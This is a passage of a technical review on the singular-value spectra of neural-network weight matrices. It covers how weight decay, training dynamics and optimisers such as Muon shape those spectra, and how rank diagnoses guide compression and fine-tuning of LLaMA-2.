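The argument also applies to the up matrix. For one hidden unit, the layer computes h = φ(g)·u, where g comes from the gate matrix, u from the up matrix, and φ is the activation function. If d is the gradient at h, the up matrix receives d·φ(g) and the gate matrix receives d·u·φ′(g). When g is strongly negative, φ(g) and φ′(g) are both close to zero, so neither matrix receives much gradient from that unit. Gating therefore can't by itself explain why the gate matrix would be low-rank when the up matrix is not.

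Gating may also affect the down matrix. Staats and colleagues found that its smallest singular values overlapped with the activations in block 10 of Pythia, which has no gate, but not in Llama, which has one. They suspect that the gate makes some of the down matrix's weights redundant, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the gate's effect.

### Weight decay on the query–key product

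Weight decay has the best evidence, because researchers have changed it and measured the result. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, start from the fact that attention scores depend on the query and key matrices through their product. For one head, write this product as W = ABᵀ, with A the transposed key matrix and B the transposed query matrix. Training with a squared penalty of strength δ minimises

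L(ABᵀ) + (δ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

Many pairs of A and B give the same product, and training can lower the penalty by choosing the cheapest pair. To find its cost, decompose W as UΣVᵀ. The sum of its singular values is then

Σσᵢ = trace(UᵀABᵀV) ≤ ‖A‖·‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because (‖A‖ − ‖B‖)² can't be negative. Choosing A = U√Σ and B = V√Σ makes both steps equalities, since each matrix then has a squared norm of Σσᵢ. The smallest possible penalty for building W is therefore δ·Σσᵢ. This means that penalizing the squared entries of two matrices amounts to penalizing the nuclear norm of their product, which is the sum of its singular values.

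The difference matters for small singular values. Kobayashi and colleagues work out a simple case in which a linear model is fitted to a target matrix. The penalty divides every singular value by 1 + δ if the model uses a single weight matrix, whereas with a product of matrices it subtracts δ from each, down to a minimum of zero. For a target with singular values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and a δ of 0.4, the single matrix ends with 0.71, 0.57, 0.43, 0.29 and 0.14, so it keeps rank 5. The product ends with 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, so its rank falls to 3.

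This effect can appear before the model converges. Under continuous gradient descent, the loss changes AᵀA and BᵀB equally, leaving their difference unchanged, while the penalty shrinks that difference in proportion to e^(−2δt). Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the ordinary penalty and the nuclear-norm penalty therefore approach each other exponentially fast, long before training reaches a minimum. The nuclear norm also depends only on the singular values, so rotating the singular vectors doesn't change it. Low rank caused by weight decay therefore reflects regularisation and gives no reason to think the singular vectors have stopped changing.

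### How strong the effect of decay is

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter language model and an image classifier, varying weight decay only in the attention layers. They measured rank as the share of singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach 95% of the sum of all singular values. Stronger decay lowered the rank of both the query–key and the value–output products, and the common setting of 0.1 gave a visibly lower rank than no decay.

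Han and colleagues used the same measure on OLMo-2-1B and found almost full rank at a weight decay of 0.1. A weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query–key product but left the value–output product close to full rank. In their Llama-2-style models, the rank of the value–output product hardly changed as weight decay rose to 1.0, then collapsed at higher values, along with the model's performance.

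Short training alone probably doesn't explain the weak effect of weight decay at 0.1. The smaller OLMo runs took about 14,300 steps, over which decay alone would shrink a weight by only about a quarter at 0.1, compared with 96% at 1.0. But the publicly released OLMo-2-1B trained for far longer and is also nearly full-rank. Han and colleagues saw somewhat lower ranks in models trained with a different learning-rate schedule, so the effect of a given decay seems to depend on other training settings.

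The derivation treats the query–key and value–output products alike, so it doesn't explain why decay affects one so much more. Rotary position encoding could be part of the reason. LLaMA and OLMo-2 rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position, but no such rotation acts between the value and output matrices. With the rotation, the attention scores don't depend only on the query–key product. Scale can then be shifted between the query and key matrices only within matching pairs of rows, and the minimum penalty becomes the sum of the products of these pairs' norms. This pushes whole pairs towards zero instead of arbitrary directions.

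Kobayashi and colleagues also checked LLaMA-2 7B. In nearly every head, the squared norms of the factors matched the nuclear norm of their product, as the theory requires. The match is weak evidence that weight decay lowered the rank, because the two quantities would differ by only about 1% in an untrained head of that size.

An effect of this strength also cannot explain the query spectra in LLaMA-2 7B. Most of those matrices have fewer than 400 normalised singular values above 0.175, or about 12 for each of the 32 heads if the heads use separate directions. Halving the rank of every head would still leave 64 directions per head, or 2,048 in total. The steep spectrum of the whole matrix must also have another cause, such as heads that share directions or a few heads with much larger weights than the rest.

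Strong enough weight decay should completely remove some directions from the query and key matrices. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* found that the smallest singular value didn't collapse to zero in any attention matrix of the 12-layer model, so decay hadn't completely removed any directions from those matrices.

In the feed-forward part, decay has a different effect: it tends to switch off whole hidden units. Multiplying one row of the up matrix by a constant and dividing the matching column of the down matrix by it leaves the output unchanged, so by the same argument as before, the smallest penalty for that hidden unit is the product of the two norms. Switching off hidden units lowers the rank only if decay removes most of them.

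Weight decay can change the shape of the spectrum. He et al. assigned more decay to matrices with a high alpha and less to those with a low one. Alpha fell in the feed-forward matrices and rose in the attention matrices, so the gap between them narrowed. Because the decay was changed for all the matrices at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of each shift came from a matrix's own decay.

### Keys and values shared between heads

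Many newer models save memory by letting several query heads use the same key and value head. In Llama-3.1-8B, four query heads share each key and value head, so its key matrix measures 1,024 × 4,096. Sharing affects the spectrum most directly through this shape, which gives even an untrained key matrix a flatter spectrum than a square one.

Sharing one key head among four query heads also changes the balance that weight decay produces. The penalty now applies to the key matrix and the stacked query matrices. For a given query-key product, it is smallest when the key head's squared norm equals the sum of the query heads' squared norms, which makes it four times their average. An analyst who compares raw norms would therefore see a difference between query and key that is unrelated to what either has learned.

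Sharing isn't necessary for low rank, since LLaMA-2 7B has a separate key head for every query head and still has steep query and key spectra. Han and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The query–key product was the more sensitive to decay both in their Llama-2-style models, which have 32 query heads and four groups, and in OLMo-2-1B, which has 16 of each. None of these studies varied the amount of sharing in an otherwise fixed model. Explaining low rank by sharing would attribute it to the architecture, without implying convergence or regularisation.

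### A rule for fair comparison

Comparisons are most reliable within one matrix type and shape first, then across depth, and only after that between types:

1. Take a single type, such as the 32 query matrices of LLaMA-2 7B, and plot the measure for every block. Shape and role are then constant, so any trend belongs to depth. Averaging the types within each block first would mix several trends together.
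2. Compare types that have the same shape. In LLaMA-2 7B, this allows query, key, value and output in one group and gate, up and down in another. In Llama-3.1-8B, query can be compared with output and key with value, but not query with key.
3. For different shapes, divide each result by the value for a random matrix of the same shape. A stable rank of 500 is 49% of the random value for LLaMA-2's query matrix but only 32% for its up matrix, so the up matrix has moved further from its baseline. For alpha, sampling all matrices at a fixed aspect ratio serves the same purpose.
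4. Repeat the comparison with a measure that is less sensitive to the largest singular value, such as effective rank. If the order of the types changes, a few large values probably caused the original difference.

A comparison between two models also requires the same weight decay, optimiser and length of training. Otherwise, a difference that seems to come from the matrix type may come from how the models were trained.

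## How training stage and optimiser change the spectrum

A weight matrix's spectrum depends on the training stage and the optimiser. In small networks, the spectrum usually starts as a random bulk, then gains one or more spikes, and sometimes develops a broad tail. The tail can appear within ten updates or take thousands. In language models, some parts of the spectrum keep changing until late in pretraining.

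### When a spike leaves the bulk

During training, a learned component first shows up in the spectrum when its strength passes τ/Q^¼, the detection limit given earlier for random-matrix thresholding. This crossing is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition. In a square matrix, the limit is τ. Below it, the largest singular value stays at the noise edge, 2τ, and its singular vector has almost no overlap with the component. Once the component's strength θ exceeds τ, the largest singular value is θ + τ²/θ, and the squared cosine between its singular vector and the component's true direction is 1 − τ²/θ².

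The table uses a square matrix with τ = 1.

| Strength of the component | Largest singular value | Squared cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

A spike that has only just left the bulk therefore says little about the direction the network has learned.

During training, the learned component grows while the noise often shrinks. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, work out the timing for a linear network that learns to imitate a rank-one teacher matrix uvᵀ. With step size ε, the weights after t steps are

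W = aW₀ + (1 − a)uvᵀ, where a = (1 − ε)^t

If the noise in W₀ has scale τ₀, a spike appears once

1 − a > a·τ₀ / Q^¼

For a square matrix with τ₀ = 1, a has to fall below one half. At a step size of 0.01, this happens at step 69. Doubling the initial noise delays it to step 110.

The loss in this model is proportional to a², so it has already fallen by 75% when the spike appears. Most of that fall comes from shrinking the random weights, but the teacher's direction is also half learned by then. A spectrum without spikes is therefore weak evidence that a matrix has learned nothing.

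Park and colleagues find a regime of very large steps in which training is unstable or produces spikes that don't align with the teacher, and a power-law spectrum eventually develops. A power-law tail can therefore be a sign that the learning rate was too high.

### Where the bulk-and-spikes picture fails

The standard BBP formula assumes that the added component is independent of the noise, but in a real network each update depends on the initial weights. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) extends the theory to this case and defines the "BBP time" as the first step at which a singular value leaves the bulk. In the paper's linear networks, this time was nearly the same at every width under one common rule for scaling learning rates and initial weights, but varied strongly with width under another.

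Lauditi and colleagues found that their image classifiers matched the theory on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. A few spikes separated from the bulk, which otherwise stayed in place over thousands of steps. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the bulk itself shifted towards smaller values and developed a tail on the right. The spectra of GPT-style models trained on 4 billion tokens of web text changed even more, and the team concludes that a fixed bulk with a few spikes doesn't describe them.

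The proposed explanation for the difference is the number of outputs, since a language model chooses among about 50,000 tokens. In a simplified linear network with many outputs, the whole bulk of the spectrum also changed shape, although the solution covers only one training step. The explanation is plausible, but the datasets differ in many other ways, so the effect of the number of outputs has not yet been isolated.

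In *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, Garrod and Keating (2026) offer a reason why the number of classes should matter. When a classifier keeps training after it fits all its examples, the internal features of each class often gather around the class mean, which is called neural collapse. If it extends to a hidden layer, the rows of that layer's weight matrix are combinations of the class means, so the matrix's rank can't exceed the number of classes.

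They prove that this structure holds at the optimum of a simplified network with weight decay, in which the features entering the last layers can take any value. This links the end of training to low rank, but the limit it sets on rank is the number of classes, so a ten-class network is limited to rank 10, while 50,000 classes would place no limit on a matrix 4,096 wide.

### From spikes to a broad tail

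The multiplicative-noise theory described earlier traces heavy tails to the randomness of small-batch training. Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, removed that randomness by using the whole dataset for every update. Their two-layer network had 1,500 hidden units, and their training set had 2,000 examples with 1,000 features each. The labels depended on a single direction in the input, plus noise. They trained only the first layer and fitted the second afterwards.

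One step of ordinary gradient descent barely changed the spectrum at a learning rate of 0.1 but produced a spike at a rate of 2,000. With Adam, a rate of 1 was enough to produce a spike. After ten large steps with either optimiser, the interaction between the spike and the bulk had produced a heavy tail. At a learning rate of 0.1, the tail took up to 10,000 steps to appear.

Adam needs a much smaller learning rate because its first update moves nearly every weight by a similar amount, however small the gradient is. If the gradient is close to rank one, the update is roughly the learning rate η times a rank-one matrix of plus and minus ones, whose singular value is √(1,500 × 1,000), or about 1,225. The initial weights have a standard deviation of 1, so the BBP threshold is (1,500 × 1,000)^¼, or about 35. A spike should therefore appear once η exceeds about 0.03. This fits the experiment reasonably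 well, since Adam did not improve generalisation at rates below 0.01.

The best-generalising networks had alphas between 2 and 2.5, within the range usually associated with good training. However, the target depended on only one direction, so a rank-one matrix could have represented it. The broad tail therefore doesn't measure how many directions the task requires.

In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022), a target that depended on five directions produced five large spikes and a heavy-tailed bulk. The optimiser and learning rate also affected the spectrum. In similar experiments, gradient descent left it unchanged, stochastic gradient descent produced one spike, and Adam produced a heavy tail. The networks with heavy tails generalised best.

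### How long the tail takes to appear

Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, measures the time from the start of training to the first heavy-tailed checkpoint. The study covers 330 runs of a similar two-layer network, with 200, 500 or 1,000 input features. A checkpoint counts as heavy-tailed if it meets four conditions:

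- The estimated exponent lies between 1.4 and 3.0.
- The power-law fit is close enough, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of at most 0.35.
- The largest eigenvalues hold no more than 85% of the tail's total.
- The effective rank has risen since the spectrum had only a spike.

Among the Adam runs that reached this point, the time followed

time ≈ C · Δ^−0.626 · d^0.772

where d is the number of input features and Δ is the distance between the spike and the edge of the bulk after the first update. Doubling the gap cuts the predicted time by 35%, while doubling d at the same gap raises it by 71%. The formula explains 68% of the variation. Extrapolating it to a language model would be risky, because every run used the same kind of target and at most 1,000 features.

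Some runs never developed a heavy tail. Leaving them out would underestimate how long the tail takes to appear, so Liu also fitted a survival model, in which a run that stops at step 200 without a tail counts as taking more than 200 steps. Including d improved that model too.

Gradient descent did not meet the four conditions at any tested learning rate, even when it produced a spike. But Kothapalli and colleagues obtained heavy tails with gradient descent, so the result probably depends on the learning rates and the definition of a heavy tail.

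A spike need not turn into a tail under Adam either. If every gradient is a multiple of the same rank-one matrix, Adam's updates also have rank one, so they enlarge the spike and leave the bulk unchanged. A tail forms only if the gradients spread into other directions.

A companion paper, *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (Liu, 2026), derives a law of the same form for Adam in an idealised Gaussian model. The proof assumes that the first spike leaves a power-law pattern at the edge of the bulk, and then shows how Adam transmits that pattern to the weights. It therefore explains the timing better than the origin of the power law.

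The exponent of a heavy tail at the end of training doesn't show when the weights converged. A run that develops a heavy tail at step 5 and one that develops it at step 190 may have similar exponents at step 200, even though the first has had 195 steps to settle and the second only ten. The step at which the tail first appears doesn't date convergence either, because the singular vectors may continue to rotate afterwards.

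### What changes during language-model pretraining

Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining, so researchers can follow the same matrices over 143,000 steps. Staats and colleagues repeated their comparison of singular vectors with activation directions at each checkpoint for block 10 of the 410-million-parameter model.

At the start of training, the directions with large singular values did not overlap with the activations. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through, they had begun to align in every type of matrix. The alignment then grew considerably in the query, key and value matrices but disappeared in the attention-output matrix.

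The smallest singular values changed last. Their directions in the down matrix overlapped significantly only late in pretraining, and the overlap in the up matrix rose sharply. Truncation removes these directions first, so a rank that seems high enough at an early checkpoint may be too low for the finished model.

The spectrum of the value matrix in block 20 also kept changing, with much stronger outliers at step 143,000 than at step 50,000. This is direct evidence against assuming that a matrix's spectrum settles early in training.

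The alignment measurements don't show when the singular vectors stopped moving, because the activations also change during training. A singular vector can rotate with the activations while its overlap with them stays the same. Comparing the singular vectors of successive checkpoints avoids this problem.

### The free-energy measure

Wilson and colleagues approach the question of model quality through Bayesian statistics. The marginal likelihood of a network's features is the probability they give to the training labels, averaged over possible final-layer weights. Its negative logarithm is the free energy, so a lower value is better. If the final layer fits the labels exactly with the smallest possible weights, the part that differs between models depends only on the final weight matrix W:

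F = (λ/2m) · trace(WᵀW) − (1/2m) · log det(WᵀW) + ½ log(2π/λ)

Here m is the number of outputs and λ sets how strongly the prior favours small weights. The first term rises with the average eigenvalue of WᵀW, while the second falls as the product of the eigenvalues grows.

The measure needs no data, and it correlated with published accuracy in three groups of models:

| Models | Accuracy measured on | Correlation with free energy |
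|---|---|---|
| Vision models, excluding transformers and models with dropout | ImageNet | −0.71 |
| Six Pythia models, 410 million to 12 billion parameters | LAMBADA, a word-prediction test | −0.66 |
| Six Qwen3.5 models, 2 to 397 billion parameters | MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning | −0.77 |

The vision result is the most informative because it covers many architectures. The two language-model results cover only six models each, and rank correlations as large as theirs would arise by chance about 17% and 10% of the time. The models within each language family also differ greatly in size, and almost anything that changes steadily with size will correlate with accuracy.

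The measure failed on vision transformers, where the older heavy-tail measures did equally badly. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dividing these networks into features and a final layer may be too crude. The measure also failed on vision models that apply dropout, the random removal of features during training, just before the final layer.

### A measure that favours flat spectra

The best λ for a given matrix is m/trace(WᵀW). At this value, the free energy becomes a constant plus

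½ log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

The two means are equal only if all the eigenvalues are equal, so the free energy is lowest for a perfectly flat spectrum. The next table shows how much higher the free energy is for other idealised spectra.

| Spectrum | Excess free energy |
|---|---|
| Flat | 0 |
| Power law, alpha 4 | 0.04 |
| Power law, alpha 3 | 0.10 |
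| Power law, alpha 2.5 | 0.22 |
| Power law, alpha 2.2 | 0.48 |
| Random, 4-to-1 matrix | 0.07 |
| Random, square matrix | 0.50 |

Among pure power laws, a heavier tail makes the free energy worse. Wilson and colleagues used the best λ for each vision model, so their correlation of −0.71 means the more accurate models tended to have flatter final layers by this measure. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that heavier tails are better.

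Flattening a matrix wouldn't necessarily improve a network, because a randomly chosen matrix with perpendicular columns of equal length has the lowest possible free energy even if the network guesses at random. The formula applies only to final layers that already fit their training data. Language models generally don't fit their training data exactly, so for them the correlation is empirical and lacks the same theoretical support.

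Wilson and colleagues find an optimal heaviness using the High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur model described earlier. They define heaviness as h = κ/β, where κ controls the repulsion between eigenvalues and β sets the rate of the exponential cutoff. For a fixed λ, the free energy has a single minimum in h. With h at that minimum, a larger κ lowers the free energy further.

Their vision and language models took opposite paths:

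- In ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, κ stayed roughly constant while h fell. Test error was lowest when h reached its predicted optimum.
- In Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B, h reached its optimum early. After that, κ rose as test error fell.

The name "heaviness" is misleading in both cases. If κ is constant, changing β only rescales the eigenvalues, so the fall in h for ResNet-50 mostly reflects smaller weights. The match with test error also follows partly from how λ was chosen. Wilson and colleagues set λ from the average eigenvalue at the epoch with the lowest test error, and the formula then places the optimum where the average eigenvalue equals that value. Choosing λ separately at each epoch gave a poor correlation, and they list the after-the-fact tuning of λ as a limitation.

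For the language models, a rising κ at the optimal h narrows the spectrum, at least when the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero. The average eigenvalue then stays fixed, and the variance is proportional to 1 + 2/κ. Raising κ from 2 to 10 would cut the variance by 40%. On this reading, the final layers of the Pythia models improved as their tails became lighter relative to their average.

These findings mainly concern final layers, whereas the argument for low alphas is based on averages over all layers. Both could hold in the same network, but together they mean that a heavier tail cannot be assumed to be better in any single matrix.

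### Alpha below 2, overfitting and grokking

In heavy-tailed self-regularization theory, an alpha below 2 is a warning sign of overfitting, which usually develops late in training. But a low alpha can also appear early. Liu's definition of onset includes exponents as low as 1.4, and some runs met it within a few steps.

A few growing eigenvalues can push the fitted exponent alpha below the supposed boundary of 2. Suppose that 50 eigenvalues in the tail give an alpha of 2.2. If five of them grow tenfold while the other 45 and the start of the tail stay the same, alpha falls to 1.94.

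Experiments partly support the warning. In Liu's study, test error didn't fall steadily as tails became heavier, and networks with the heaviest tails didn't reliably generalise better. This is consistent with an intermediate optimum but doesn't show that the optimum is at 2.

Alpha can also fail to detect overfitting. Wilson's ResNet-50 models reached 99% training accuracy by epoch 25, and training continued to epoch 200. Their test error changed over that period, while κ hardly changed. Alpha does not depend on the overall size of the weights, so it would not detect the part of this change that came from rescaling them.

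In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and then, long afterwards, begins to perform well on new ones. If a spike appears in the spectrum at the same time, the network may have just learned the structure behind it, or that structure may have been growing earlier and only then become strong enough to cross the BBP threshold, below which it produces no separate spike.

Suppose a square matrix already contains a useful component of strength 1, hidden in noise with τ = 3. The training loss keeps the component in place while weight decay shrinks the noise by 0.01% per step. The spike appears only when τ falls to 1, after about 11,000 steps. The network learned the component much earlier, and the spike appears late only because the noise took that long to fade. Distinguishing this case from late learning requires testing whether earlier checkpoints already contain the direction,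 for example by projecting their weights onto it.

### Muon and flatter spectra

Most of the spectra discussed so far come from networks trained with stochastic gradient descent or Adam. Muon, a newer optimiser that Moonshot used for its Kimi K2 language model, changes the spectrum of each update directly. It replaces the momentum matrix M = UΣVᵀ, a running average of the gradients, with UVᵀ. The singular directions stay the same, but every singular value becomes 1.

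For a momentum matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1, plain momentum would move the weights 100 times as far along the first direction as along the third. Muon moves them equally far along all three. One would expect this to produce flatter weight spectra, and several comparisons with Adam confirm it:

- *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports a higher stable rank and entropy under Muon for the query, key and value matrices throughout training.
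- *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) finds flatter spectra from the start of training by four different measures, averaged over ten random seeds. Adam's spectra fluctuated more during training and depended more on the initial weights.
- *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks that classify three-dimensional shapes. Stable and effective ranks were higher under Muon in most layers of all three architectures.

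Muon makes low-rank structure less likely, at least by these measures. The difference comes from the update rule, so it doesn't mean a Muon-trained matrix is further from convergence.

The value of a flat spectrum may depend on the task. Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) compare Muon with AdamW (Adam with decoupled weight decay) in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, a paper written almost entirely by an AI system under their supervision. Muon achieved the lower loss in a small language model, where AdamW's stable rank collapsed, but AdamW performed better in a small vision transformer, where its stable rank did not collapse. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from three runs per optimiser.

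### HTMuon

Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *HTMuon* that Muon flattens its updates too much. Muon gives every singular direction the same weight, although those with small singular values tend to contain more noise. HTMuon instead raises each singular value of the momentum matrix to a power p, usually 0.125. A power of 0 gives Muon, and a power of 1 gives ordinary momentum.

With p = 0.125, the singular values 10, 1 and 0.1 become 1.33, 1 and 0.75. The largest is less than twice the smallest, so HTMuon is much closer to Muon than to ordinary momentum.

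If the k-th singular value is proportional to k^−s, the number of eigenvalues above λ is proportional to λ^(−1/(2s)), so alpha is 1 + 1/(2s). Raising the singular values to the power p changes alpha to 1 + 1/(2sp). For s = 1, ordinary momentum has an alpha of 1.5 and HTMuon's update has an alpha of 5, while Muon's update has no power-law tail.

Pang and colleagues trained LLaMA models on web text and a small GPT-2 model on a similar dataset. The table gives the models' perplexities, where lower is better. For the largest model, they applied HTMuon only every fifth step to save time.

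| Model | AdamW | Muon | HTMuon |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 60 million parameters | 31.85 | 28.80 | 27.88 |
| LLaMA, 135 million | 23.33 | 22.23 | 21.25 |
| LLaMA, 350 million | 16.96 | 16.81 | 16.79 |
| LLaMA, 1 billion | 15.11 | 14.33 | 14.17 |
| GPT-2 small | 25.19 | 22.46 | 22.20 |

HTMuon did best every time, but its advantage over Muon was much smaller in the larger models. Its loss was lower than Muon's by 0.032 and 0.045 in the two smallest LLaMA models, by 0.001 at 350 million parameters and by 0.011 at 1 billion. In a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, accuracy was 67.67% with Adam, 71.02% with Muon and 71.16% with HTMuon. Adam's lower accuracy conflicts with the advantage that Beneventano and colleagues found for AdamW in vision, although they trained their transformer on the much smaller CIFAR-10.

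HTMuon lowered alpha in most layers, as intended. *Muon$^p$* (2026), which also uses fractional powers, similarly reports that effective rank falls faster than under Muon. Lower alphas and better performance occurred together, but changing p also altered the whole course of training and reduced the overall size of the weights. The experiments support using a less uniform update but don't show whether the heavier tail in the weights caused the improvement.

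A second comparison in the same paper is weaker. Pang and colleagues report that COSMOS, a variant of Muon, had a lower alpha and a lower perplexity than Muon. But in their later results, HTMuon's perplexity is lower than that of COSMOS by 1.07 in the 60-million-parameter model and 1.04 in the 135-million-parameter model. That would put COSMOS at 28.95 and 22.29, both slightly worse than Muon.

### Whether readings from Adam-trained models carry over

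The usual ranges for alpha come from models trained with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, and the thresholds published for LLaMA-2 come from models trained with AdamW. Both need rechecking before they are applied to models trained with Muon. In the language-model experiments above, Muon achieved lower perplexity than AdamW at every size, while other studies found that it produces weights with flatter spectra than Adam does. Someone who took a steep spectrum as a sign of good training could therefore rank the better model lower.

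It is less clear how much alpha itself shifts, because Pang and colleagues mainly compare alpha between Muon and its variants, and use stable rank, effective rank and entropy for the comparisons with Adam. A flatter spectrum often has a higher alpha, but not always, because alpha describes only the upper tail.

The threshold test can hide the difference between optimisers because its target fixes the share of singular values removed. If Muon flattened every matrix, the threshold k would rise, and many matrices could still be classified as low-rank components. An analyst comparing two optimisers should therefore apply the same k to both models and compare how much energy each truncation discards.

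Alpha and stable rank may still be useful within a series of Muon-trained models once someone has compared them with measured performance. The random baseline for a matrix of a given shape does not depend on the optimiser, and neither does the procedure for testing truncation on held-out data. If a model was pretrained with one optimiser and fine-tuned with another, the analyst should examine the pretrained weights and the fine-tuning change separately, because their spectra may reflect different update rules.

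## Using the diagnosis to set ranks and choose what to fine-tune

Jaiswal and colleagues use the threshold test to decide how far to truncate each matrix and which matrices to train afterwards. Their compression results show that unequal ranks work much better than equal ones. Their fine-tuning results are harder to interpret, because the matrices they chose to train were also the ones that truncation had damaged.

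### Compression with threshold ranks

Jaiswal and colleagues compressed LLaMA-2 7B and measured its perplexity on C4, where the original model scores 7.03. The table compares their threshold ranks with uniform ranks, which cut every matrix by the same share. The last two columns use ASVD, a method that scales each weight matrix by the typical size of its inputs before truncating it. A dash marks a run that produced no valid perplexity.

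| Rank reduction | Uniform | Threshold | Threshold, then fine-tuned | Uniform with ASVD | Threshold with ASVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.58 | 7.13 | 7.15 | 7.24 | 7.05 |
| 20% | 16.43 | 8.28 | 7.40 | 7.75 | 7.21 |
| 30% | 91.99 | 14.41 | 8.18 | 8.85 | 7.87 |
| 40% | – | 78.17 | 9.47 | 11.33 | 9.75 |
| 50% | – | 1,836.62 | 11.87 | 17.03 | 14.76 |

At a 30% reduction in rank, threshold ranks gave a perplexity of 14.41 and uniform ranks 91.99. The advantage is larger than these perplexities suggest, because the threshold model also takes less space. Factorising every matrix at 70% of its full rank would take about 11% more storage than the original matrices, while the threshold ranks shrink the whole model by 14%. Threshold ranks also gave lower perplexity in LLaMA-2 13B (8.66 against 13.99) and Mistral-7B (30.69 against 6,746).

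But truncating the matrices labelled as low-rank components (LRCs) can still harm the model. Only the 10% reduction was nearly harmless. The 30% reduction doubled the perplexity of LLaMA-2 7B, and the 50% reduction, which leaves 0.67 of the parameters, makes the model useless until it is retrained.

The ASVD columns show that, at a 50% reduction, keeping the threshold ranks but choosing the directions with ASVD lowered perplexity from 1,837 to 14.76. The ranks were therefore workable, and most of the damage came from using the raw weights to choose the directions. With ASVD in both models, switching from uniform to threshold ranks lowered perplexity only from 17.03 to 14.76.

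Threshold ranks also did well on practical tasks at a 25% reduction, without calibration data. The compressed model answered 71.9% of factual questions correctly, compared with 79.0% for the original and 34.6% with uniform ranks. SVD-LLM, which uses sample inputs to minimise the error in each layer's output, reached 72.0%. GPT-4 graded conversation and summarisation out of ten, giving threshold ranks 6.09 and 6.46, and SVD-LLM 5.79 and 6.12.

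### Training only the low-rank components

After truncation, Jaiswal and colleagues trained the thin factors of the LRCs on about 0.7 million tokens of C4 and froze the other matrices, the N-LRCs. The fine-tuned column in the table shows the results, including the recovery from 1,837 to 11.87.

Jaiswal and colleagues then took two copies of the 50% compressed model and trained the LRCs in one and the N-LRCs in the other, for 10,000 steps with the same settings. Training the N-LRCs gave a clearly higher loss, even though they had about three times as many trainable parameters. Training the LRCs was also about twice as fast. They conclude that LRCs learn better because their gradients carry richer information.

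A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning repairs the damage from truncation. Truncation removed most of the LRCs' directions and left the N-LRCs nearly intact, so the LRCs had much more to regain. Training the N-LRCs is also a poor way to make up for the loss. Once truncation has removed an input direction from a query matrix, that part of a token's vector no longer affects the attention scores, whatever happens to the value matrix in the same block. Earlier blocks could learn to move the missing information into a surviving direction, but this is less direct than training the query matrix's own factors, which can turn the surviving directions towards more useful ones.

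The compression results support this explanation in two ways:

- **The gain grew with the damage.** Fine-tuning didn't help at a 10% reduction, where perplexity went from 7.13 to 7.15, but it cut the loss by about 0.6 at 30% and 5.0 at 50%. This evidence is imperfect, because a smaller reduction also produces fewer LRCs to train.
- **Better truncation achieved most of the same recovery.** At a 50% reduction, ASVD with the same ranks achieved about 96% of the fall in loss that fine-tuning did, without any training. At 20% and 30%, it did better than fine-tuning.

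Training only the LRCs also beat training the whole compressed model in several tests. A likely reason is that the training settings, which were the same for both, suited the smaller set of parameters better. Full fine-tuning trains the LRCs too, so the difference can't come from parameters it leaves out.

LRC-only training of the 30% compressed model also did better on six reasoning tasks, averaging 77.5% against 67.7% for full fine-tuning. One yes/no task, CoinFlip, accounts for 80% of that gap. LRC-only training reached 98.7% on CoinFlip, while full fine-tuning stayed at 51.3%, about the level of guessing. Full fine-tuning of the uncompressed model reached 75.0%, so the task was learnable, and full fine-tuning of the compressed model might have worked with a different learning rate.

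LRC-only training shows a smaller advantage when compared with LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the frozen weights. At a 30% reduction, LoRA reached a perplexity of 8.21 and LRC-only training reached 8.18. At 50%, LoRA reached 12.48 and LRC-only training 11.87. The gap became large only at 70%, where LoRA reached 382 and LRC-only training 48.

### The missing control

Training only the LRCs of an uncompressed model would distinguish a real difference in learning ability from the repair of compression damage. Jaiswal and colleagues tested full fine-tuning, LoRA and GaLore on the uncompressed LLaMA-2 7B, but they don't report training only its LRCs.

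The experiment would start by labelling the matrices of the original model without truncating any of them. Separate copies would then train on a new task, since a model that has already learned the data has little left to gain:

- One copy trains only the LRCs.
- One trains only the N-LRCs.
- Several train random sets of matrices with as many parameters as the LRCs.
- One trains all the query and key matrices, whatever their labels.

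Every copy needs the same data and a learning rate tuned for its own set of matrices. If the LRCs still learn best, the spectrum identifies matrices that are worth training. If their advantage disappears, the original result came mostly from repair. If training all the query and key matrices works just as well, matrices can be chosen by type, without computing a spectrum.

A second experiment could truncate the N-LRCs instead, until the loss rises by the same amount, and then train each group in turn. This would show whether training the truncated group always gives the better result.

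### Ranks from effective rank

*Layer-wise Dynamic Rank for Compressing Large Language Models* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents D-Rank, a method that replaces the threshold count with an effective rank. D-Rank computes the effective rank from the squared singular values of each weight matrix after scaling the matrix by its inputs, so its values aren't comparable with an effective rank computed from raw weights.

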